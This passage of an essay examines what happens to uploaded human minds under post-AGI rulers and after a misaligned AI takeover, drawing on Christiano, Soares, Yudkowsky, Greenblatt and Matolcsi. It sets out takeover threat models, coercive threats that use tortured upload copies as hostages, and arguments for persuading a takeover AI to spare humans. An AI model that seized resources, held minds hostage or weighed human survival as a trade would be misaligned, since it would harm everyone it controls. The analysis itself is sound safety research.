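Suppose running every upload takes 0.1% of all resources. If Leila needs resources only for her palace, but some of her old friends are uploads, she can ask for 1.1% instead of 1% to keep the uploads running as well. Oskar's result falls from 0.99 to 0.989, a loss that would hardly justify a war. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect bargains of this kind. Even if most people care little about digital minds, those who do care could pay the others to treat digital minds better, as long as the cost was low.

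Supporting uploads would still take few resources if both rulers always wanted to build more. Whichever ruler cared about uploads would build a tenth of one per cent fewer gardens or temples.

If neither ruler cared about the uploads, nobody would ask for the 0.1%. Leila, with her palace, might leave the machines running because she had no other use for them. Oskar would always want them for something else, since switching off the uploads would raise his result by 0.001. So an indifferent ruler is more dangerous to uploads if he is scale-hungry.

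The more rulers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will support uploads. Suppose one person in ten cares enough about uploads to pay for them. The chance that at least one of two randomly chosen rulers does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, but with a hundred rulers it is over 99.99%. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly count concentrated power as an obstacle to good outcomes because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right moral views. But rulers are not a random sample. People who seize power may care less about others than most of us do, though they would probably also have relatives among the uploads.

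The 0.1% would be enough for uploads whose values a simulation can satisfy. An uploaded conservationist who wants real forests on real planets also has values that take vast resources to satisfy, but she has nothing to offer Leila or Oskar in exchange for a planet.

### Whether a small share stays safe

After the first agreement, Leila has 1% of the world and Oskar has 99%. She would want to know whether she would still have her 1% in a thousand years.

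An argument about board games gives her some hope. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. An extra move never hurts, so both players would win, which is impossible. In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied a similar idea to competition over the long-term future. If people with AI that serves them control 99% of resources, and AI with alien goals controls 1%, people might hope to keep about 99% of the influence, because they could have their own AI copy whatever the alien AI did to grow.

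Christiano lists several exceptions, and many of them would apply to rulers:

- Leila's AI might not be as good at pursuing her aims as Oskar's is at pursuing his, especially if hers are harder to specify.
- Somebody might talk her out of her values or trick her into giving up her resources.
- She might spend her share on living well now while Oskar invested his.
- Her values, or those of the AI systems that act for her, might drift over time.
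- The rulers might be able to destroy things as well as compete for them, and whoever minded the damage more would be easier to threaten.

Oskar could also gain from caring less about drift in his AI systems' goals. If he didn't mind exactly which goals his future systems had, as long as they came from him, he could redesign them as fast as he liked, while Leila had to check every new version of hers. If he spent half of his 99% on an army, copying his investments would not help her much, and she would need allies or an agreement that somebody enforced.

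Uploaded people would be even worse off, because the assumption is only that people who control resources keep their share of influence, and uploads might control none.

### When uploads become hostages

Suppose the rulers are both scale-hungry and have agreed on half each. Oskar also can't bear the thought of uploads suffering, and Leila doesn't care either way. She has the uploads' files, and tells him she will copy them and torture the copies unless he gives her part of his half.

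Suppose the torture would take 1% of all resources, and Oskar thinks it would be a hundred times as bad as using those resources for temples would be good. If Leila carried out the threat, her result would fall only from 0.50 to 0.49, but his would fall from 0.5 to −0.5. He would do better to hand over everything and get 0.

She could have threatened to withhold something good instead. If she had been letting him build temples on 1% of all resources, taken from her half, he would lose only 0.01 if she stopped. Threats to cause harm usually give the person making them more leverage for the same sacrifice, which is why *Convergence and Compromise* treats them as more worrying.

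Oskar might go to war before she could hurt anyone. War is worth 0.4 to him, so he would give her up to 0.1 to avoid it. But if her AI would begin the torture as soon as he attacked, war would be worth −0.6 to him, which is worse than giving her everything.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a threat to mistreat animals, but uploads would make even better hostages, because Leila could make millions of copies from one stolen file and prove she had them by letting Oskar talk to one. Oskar's concern for uploads would protect them as long as the rulers only traded, but it would also give Leila a reason to threaten them. If he didn't care about them, she would gain nothing by torturing them, though he might delete them to make room for temples.

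Threats could do enormous harm even if people use few resources to carry them out. *Convergence and Compromise* considers a future in which people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats. If bad things matter as much as good ones, this lowers the value of the future by at most two percentage points, one for the resources lost and one for the harm they do. If bad things matter a hundred times as much, the whole future is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

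Oskar could try to deter such threats by having his AI refuse all such demands. If Leila knew this before she made the threat, she would have no reason to spend 1% on it. But she might already have set her own AI to carry it out automatically, hoping he would give in. If neither ruler could back down, the copies would suffer.

Negotiators who can read each other's code might avoid this. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises work by DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024), who show that sufficiently transparent agents have selfish reasons to avoid catastrophic failures. If all of them use the right strategies, each gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least. In the dispute over gardens and temples, that would guarantee each ruler about 40%, since neither would accept less than they expect to get from war. This helps less if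 the threat of torture has already made Oskar willing to accept almost nothing.

Tobias Baumann proposed another defence in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018). Oskar would give his AI an extra, unimportant aim, such as stopping anyone from painting a certain moon green, and have it defend that aim as firmly as it defended the uploads. Leila could then get the same concessions by threatening to paint the moon, and if talks failed, nobody would suffer. This would work only if she believed that his AI would concede as much to protect the moon as to protect the uploads, and even then Oskar might lose his temples.

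### Agreements made before anyone has won

Rulers have the most to gain from an agreement while any of them could still lose. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China have 10 units of resources each and an even chance of dominating the world. The winner would have 10,000 units and the loser 1. Suppose both countries value every tenfold increase equally, which puts them between Leila in her palace and Oskar. Ten thousand is four tenfold steps above 1, so an even chance of either is worth as much to them as a guaranteed 100 units, which is two steps above 1. An agreement to split the resources evenly would give each country 5,000.

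Both would still prefer the even split until one became more than about 92% sure of winning. After that, the stronger country would want a larger share, and once it was certain of winning, it would have no selfish reason to share. Truly scale-hungry countries would gain nothing from the insurance, because to them the gamble is worth 5,000.5 units. They would need some other reason to agree, such as avoiding the damage a war would do.

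People who planned to upload could make similar agreements. Suppose everyone expects governments to hand out claims to stars. Someone who only wants enough computing to live forever could trade most of her claim for a guarantee that her running costs will be paid, and a buyer who wants as many resources as possible would gladly agree. But Forethought doubts that courts would enforce promises about a handout that no government had yet confirmed. People might also sell too cheaply. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth, and most people, short of money and unfamiliar with shares, quickly sold theirs for very little. Forethought suggests limiting how much of a future claim a person can stake, perhaps to 10%.

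Rulers have nobody above them to enforce their agreements. They might instead grow at the same rate, watch each other, and punish small breaches before they grow into large ones. According to Forethought, this requires that each side can see what the other has, that neither can win everything with a single breach, and that both care enough about the future. American and Soviet arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections, but a ruler might develop a decisive AI capability in secret.

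Rulers who expected to live forever would presumably care a lot about the future. That makes the threat of punishment for breaking an agreement more effective, but Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that it also makes states bargain harder, because they will have to live with the terms for longer. A temporary agreement would lower the stakes, as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 did by allowing for a review after thirty years. But whoever had become stronger by the time of the review could demand better terms, and uploads could lose whatever protection the first agreement gave them.

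AI might let rulers make firmer commitments. Each ruler could install a system that would damage their own side if they broke the agreement, though the other ruler would have to check that it worked. They could also build a joint army controlled by an AI that both had designed and neither could redirect. In the past, whoever captured such an army could have ruled everyone. Forethought thinks AI might make capture harder, because both sides could check the system's motives and make them tamper-proof. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that agreements of this size are possible, but is fairly unsure.

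A joint army ordered to keep the peace between rulers would resemble Yampolskiy's custodian AI. It would protect uploads only if its orders mentioned them, and someone would have to define what counts as a threat. If Leila hosted uploads and said she would switch them off unless Oskar paid to run them, that could be blackmail or an ordinary request for payment. *Convergence and Compromise* notes that existing blackmail laws don't prohibit every destructive threat of this kind, which suggests that an objective line might be very hard to draw.

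People would have the best chance of getting such an agreement to protect uploads before they uploaded, while they could still vote, strike and refuse to fight. They would also need someone to enforce that protection. Each ruler would have a reason to count the other's weapons, but a ruler who didn't care about uploads would have no reason to check how the other treated them. If each ruler had to keep a backup of every upload, one could restart people the other had deleted, but either could also hold copies of every upload hostage.

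## People kept only as stored scans, and the effect of alien civilisations

Leila and Oskar could at least tell their AI what to do. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers never intended, might take every chip, robot and power station. Suppose one did, and the only people left were scans on its disks. A few might be running in simulations, and the rest would be inactive files. Ines is one of those files. She experiences nothing, so she can't complain or bargain, and whether she ever wakes depends on the AI's goals.

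### Bodies and files

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people. It could burn the living world for energy, and anything left would freeze once the AI enclosed the Sun to collect all its light. It would also have reason to get rid of people quickly, because people who built one superintelligence might build another. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived, and most of the remaining horses are alive because somebody likes having them around.

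These reasons for destroying bodies apply less to files. Ines doesn't need an ocean or a harvest, and she can't build a rival AI. But it's hard to see why an indifferent AI would have scanned her, since scanning a brain takes work. If most people had uploaded before the takeover, their files would already exist and the AI would only have to leave them alone. It would still have no reason to spare them once it wanted the disks for something else.

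### What eight billion uploads would cost

A human body runs on about 100 watts, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). Nobody knows what an efficient upload would need, but at the same 100 watts the sum is simple:

8 × 10^9 people × 100 W = 8 × 10^11 W

The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so running everybody would take about 2 × 10^−15 of its output. Even at 14 megawatts each, which an early upload's chips might draw, eight billion people would need less than a billionth of it.

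Storing people as scans would take even fewer resources. In 2017, Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski stored data in DNA at a density of 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, scans of eight billion people, at four petabytes each, would fit in about 150 tonnes of DNA.

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to take comfort from numbers like these. He calculates that an AI would give up 4.5 × 10^−10 of its income by leaving a gap in a shell around the Sun so that sunlight could still reach Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault doesn't give to everyone who wants it. On the same scale, running eight billion uploads would cost Arnault about a thirtieth of a cent, but an AI that saw no point in running them would not spend even that.

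An AI that kept people alive would probably lose more resources through delay than through the energy they used. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive in their bodies would probably reduce the resources an AI could ever reach by less than a billionth, mostly because it would have to build its industry a little more slowly. Keeping them only as uploads might reduce those resources by a trillionth. Delay matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies. At that rate, an AI would lose a trillionth of them by setting out about two days late.

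### Why a slight concern might be enough

Paul Christiano argued in a comment on Soares's post that, when keeping people takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against them would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano expects training to give AI a messy set of preferences, and sees many ways these could include a little concern for its creators.

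Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, including any motive that comes from trade. A small motive might not be enough, mainly because the AI might be so impatient that a month's delay seemed a serious loss, because several AIs might be racing one another, or because the AI might never get round to it. People and organisations rarely act on tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their other work. He thinks the chance of such a failure is about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and works. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill, he guesses that about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance of extinction.

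A reader who found this reasoning sensible still couldn't put the chance that an AI would care "even a little bit" above 10 to 15%. Nobody has data that would settle the disagreement. Greenblatt was also estimating what would happen to people with bodies, and an AI that already had scans of everyone would have less to do to preserve them.

Soares believes that making an AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also thinks an AI might well care about something resembling humans without keeping actual humans. People who set out to preserve nature might also decide to stop wild animals from suffering, and would end up with rather different animals. Similarly, an AI that was fond of geography teachers might replace Ines with one it liked better.

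Curiosity would be a less reliable motive than affection. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* criticises a proposal by Elon Musk's xAI to build an AI that would keep people because it found them interesting. The essay imagines such an AI simulating a trillion minds, learning what it wanted to know, and then taking the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator. While still interested, the AI might treat Ines as a laboratory treats a mouse, except that it could repeat an experiment on exactly the same Ines as often as it liked.

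### When survival is worse than death

Tormenting an upload takes no more electricity than pleasing one. With a trillionth of the Sun's output, an AI could run nearly 500 copies of each of the eight billion people. Because so little energy is needed, slight cruelty in an AI would be as effective as slight kindness.

Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to have specific wishes about what happens to people, but he doesn't rule it out, since humans feature so heavily in its training. The AI might also use people as hostages, as Leila did against Oskar, and he expects such threats to produce outcomes worse than death. He also counts some survivors as dead, such as people an AI rewired to approve of it, and people it uploaded against their will who would still object after thinking it over.

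The AI might not intend any harm. The reader who gave the lower estimate expects that if a hostile AI kept some trace of concern for humans, it would almost always create crude simulated people who praised it all day. It isn't clear that such a simulation would contain anyone who could suffer, but it would not give Ines a good life.

Suppose a kind keeper is nine times as likely as a cruel one. Count deletion as 0, a pleasant life as 1, and a life under the cruel keeper as −x. Being kept is then worth

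0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × x

which is above zero only if x is less than 9. Someone who thinks endless torture is a hundred times as bad as a pleasant life is good would need the kind keeper to be more than a hundred times as likely. Such a person could reasonably prefer deletion. But Ines can't delete herself, and if the AI ran her and she found a way to end her life, it could start her again from the file. She would have had to refuse a scan or destroy her backups while she still had a body, and even that would have helped only if the AI didn't scan her by force.

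### Aliens who buy scans

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. An online supplement to the book, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, describes the most plausible story they know in which people go on living. An AI keeps records of the humans it has killed and sends probes across space. Far away, it meets aliens who are defended by their own superintelligence and want to buy a copy of the records. The aliens then run digital humans in a sort of zoo, for their own reasons.

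This wouldn't require the AI to care about anyone. If keeping Ines's file uses one unit of resources, and the AI estimates a 1% chance of finding a buyer, it should keep her as long as it expects a price above 100 units. To an AI that owns the solar system, 150 tonnes of DNA is almost nothing, so a small chance of a sale at a low price might be enough. It could also sell the same people to every buyer it met.

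Alien buyers would have to want humans in particular. The same sceptical reader pointed out that generally kind aliens might be just as happy to create a trillion other contented beings. Aliens who did want humans might want them as pets or for experiments. Even so, he thought trade with aliens was the most likely reason for an AI to keep people, and put it at 5 to 10%.

Aliens might also reward good treatment, by paying more for people who had lived well or by refusing to deal with an AI that tortured its captives. But they would have trouble verifying how the AI had treated them. The AI could torture a copy of Ines, delete it, and hand over the original file, which would contain no memory of the torture. It could also invent a person and claim that they had once lived on Earth. Perhaps an alien superintelligence could detect such frauds, but it would be judging evidence prepared by an AI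 of similar ability.

An alien buyer would give the AI a reason to keep Ines's file intact but would not give Ines any power, because she is the thing being sold. After the sale, she would depend on the aliens unless they gave her machines of her own and let her defend them.

### Aliens who compete for space

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quiet* (2021), Hanson and three colleagues estimated how soon humanity's descendants might meet an alien civilisation. They call a civilisation loud if it spreads quickly, visibly changes the space it occupies, and prevents new civilisations from arising there. Their model depends on how quickly such civilisations spread, how often they appear, and how steeply the chance of one appearing rises with time. They argue that humans arrived surprisingly early in the life of the universe, and that this makes sense if loud civilisations will soon fill it and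 prevent later ones from arising. By their estimate, loud civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

These numbers are very uncertain because we know of only one example of intelligent life. If they are roughly right, Ines would have to wait at least 200 million years for a buyer, and somebody would have to keep repairing or recopying her file.

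Rival civilisations would also increase what an AI loses by delaying, because an AI that started late would find more of the universe already taken. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), reckons the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since closer ones would already have reached Earth. He concludes that an AI that delayed by a year might lose up to one part in a hundred million of what it could reach. That is fifty times Ord's figure, but still small enough that an AI with fairly slight kindness would accept the loss.

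Competition between AIs on Earth could be much more dangerous. Christiano thought it was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If all AIs started two days late, they would lose about a trillionth of everything, but if only one of two equally matched AIs did, it might lose the whole solar system to the other. In that race, an AI with some affection for Ines might still take the chips from the machine running her.

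The same pressure would apply to uploads who had never lost control of Earth. If everybody moved into simulations and sent nothing into space, they would become what Hanson and his colleagues call a quiet civilisation, and a loud one could eventually surround them. Even a benevolent custodian AI would have to claim and fortify nearby stars, or trust its neighbours. Competition benefits whoever commands the ships and factories, so uploads would gain from it only if they were in command. Ines's keeper would have no reason to give her that role.

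### Waiting for a colder universe

Some civilisations might have a reason to store themselves. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that advanced aliens may be asleep until the universe cools. Erasing one bit of information uses at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of energy, where k is a physical constant and T is the temperature at which the computer gets rid of its heat. Space is now at about 2.7 kelvin, and its temperature will keep falling as the universe expands. A civilisation that saved its energy for more than a trillion years could therefore do up to 10^30 times as much computing with it. If Ines's keeper believed this, it might store her and honestly intend to give her a far longer life later on.

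Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting gains nothing. The present universe is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state, and a computer could use this matter to absorb the disorder it creates, one bit for each bit it erases. The temperature of space would then make no difference. Sandberg and his colleagues had assumed that a computer can get rid of this disorder only by sending it into empty space. If the critics are right, a keeper has no physical reason to tell uploads that they will be better off sleeping.

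Sleepers would also need guards. Suppose that in every million years there is a one in a thousand chance that the guards fail, change their minds or lose a war. The chance that they last a billion years is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and the chance that they last a trillion is practically zero. Sandberg and his colleagues assume that a sleeping civilisation can hold its territory against others, but an upload on somebody else's disks can't do that. Uploads could take turns staying awake to keep watch, but this would give them real power only if they also controlled the weapons and the repair robots. For Ines, the theory only gives her keeper another reason to delay waking her.

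### Trade without contact

Some writers think an AI could trade with partners it never meets, an idea called acausal trade. Slate Star Codex explains it with two players who can each simulate the other's brain. Each can see that the other will cooperate only with someone who cooperates in return, so both cooperate without communicating. In principle, the players could be in different galaxies, or even different universes if those exist.

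Matolcsi proposes a version based on simulation, an idea he traces back to Rolf Nelson in 2007. *Message to Any Future AI* also discusses Nelson's idea, among other arguments addressed to such an AI. If people do manage to align AI, Matolcsi wants them to run many simulations of worlds like ours in which a misaligned AI takes over. Any simulated AI that spared its humans would get ten real planets. An AI that had just taken over the real world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Let p be the chance that it is. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it isn't, so it should spare Earth if

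10p > 1 − p

which means p above 1 in 11.

He would give only two planets to an AI that found it necessary to kill everybody but ran their uploads, and only if experts assured him that the uploads had feelings like ours. If those uploads took up a thousandth of a planet, an AI would gain from keeping them when p was above about 1 in 2,000, but it would gain more by sparing people's bodies as well only when p was above 1 in 9. If it could collect the smaller reward without proving that the killing was necessary, an AI with p between those two values would do best to scan everyone and take the planet.

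The obvious objection is that the AI would be giving up something real to please simulators who may not exist, and whose wishes it can only guess. Matolcsi accepts that there might be so many possible simulators, with such different aims, that the AI would ignore them all. Soares, whose comments he quotes, suspects that humanity's failure may be close to certain. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, there would be so few successful versions of humanity that they could hardly secure a single star for the rest of us. Soares adds that these successful versions would have to guess what each AI wanted, and one might want paperclips while another wanted gold obelisks. Matolcsi replies that people in luckier histories could run more simulations and offer the AIs more in return, unless their success was astronomically unlikely.

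If the idea works, people in histories where humanity kept control have the bargaining power. People alive now can add a little to it by promising to honour the deal if they end up in one of those histories, and Matolcsi says his main reason for publishing was to give a future AI evidence that somebody would do so. Ines could have made the same promise before the takeover, but as a stored file she can no longer make it or find out whether the AI believed anyone else's.
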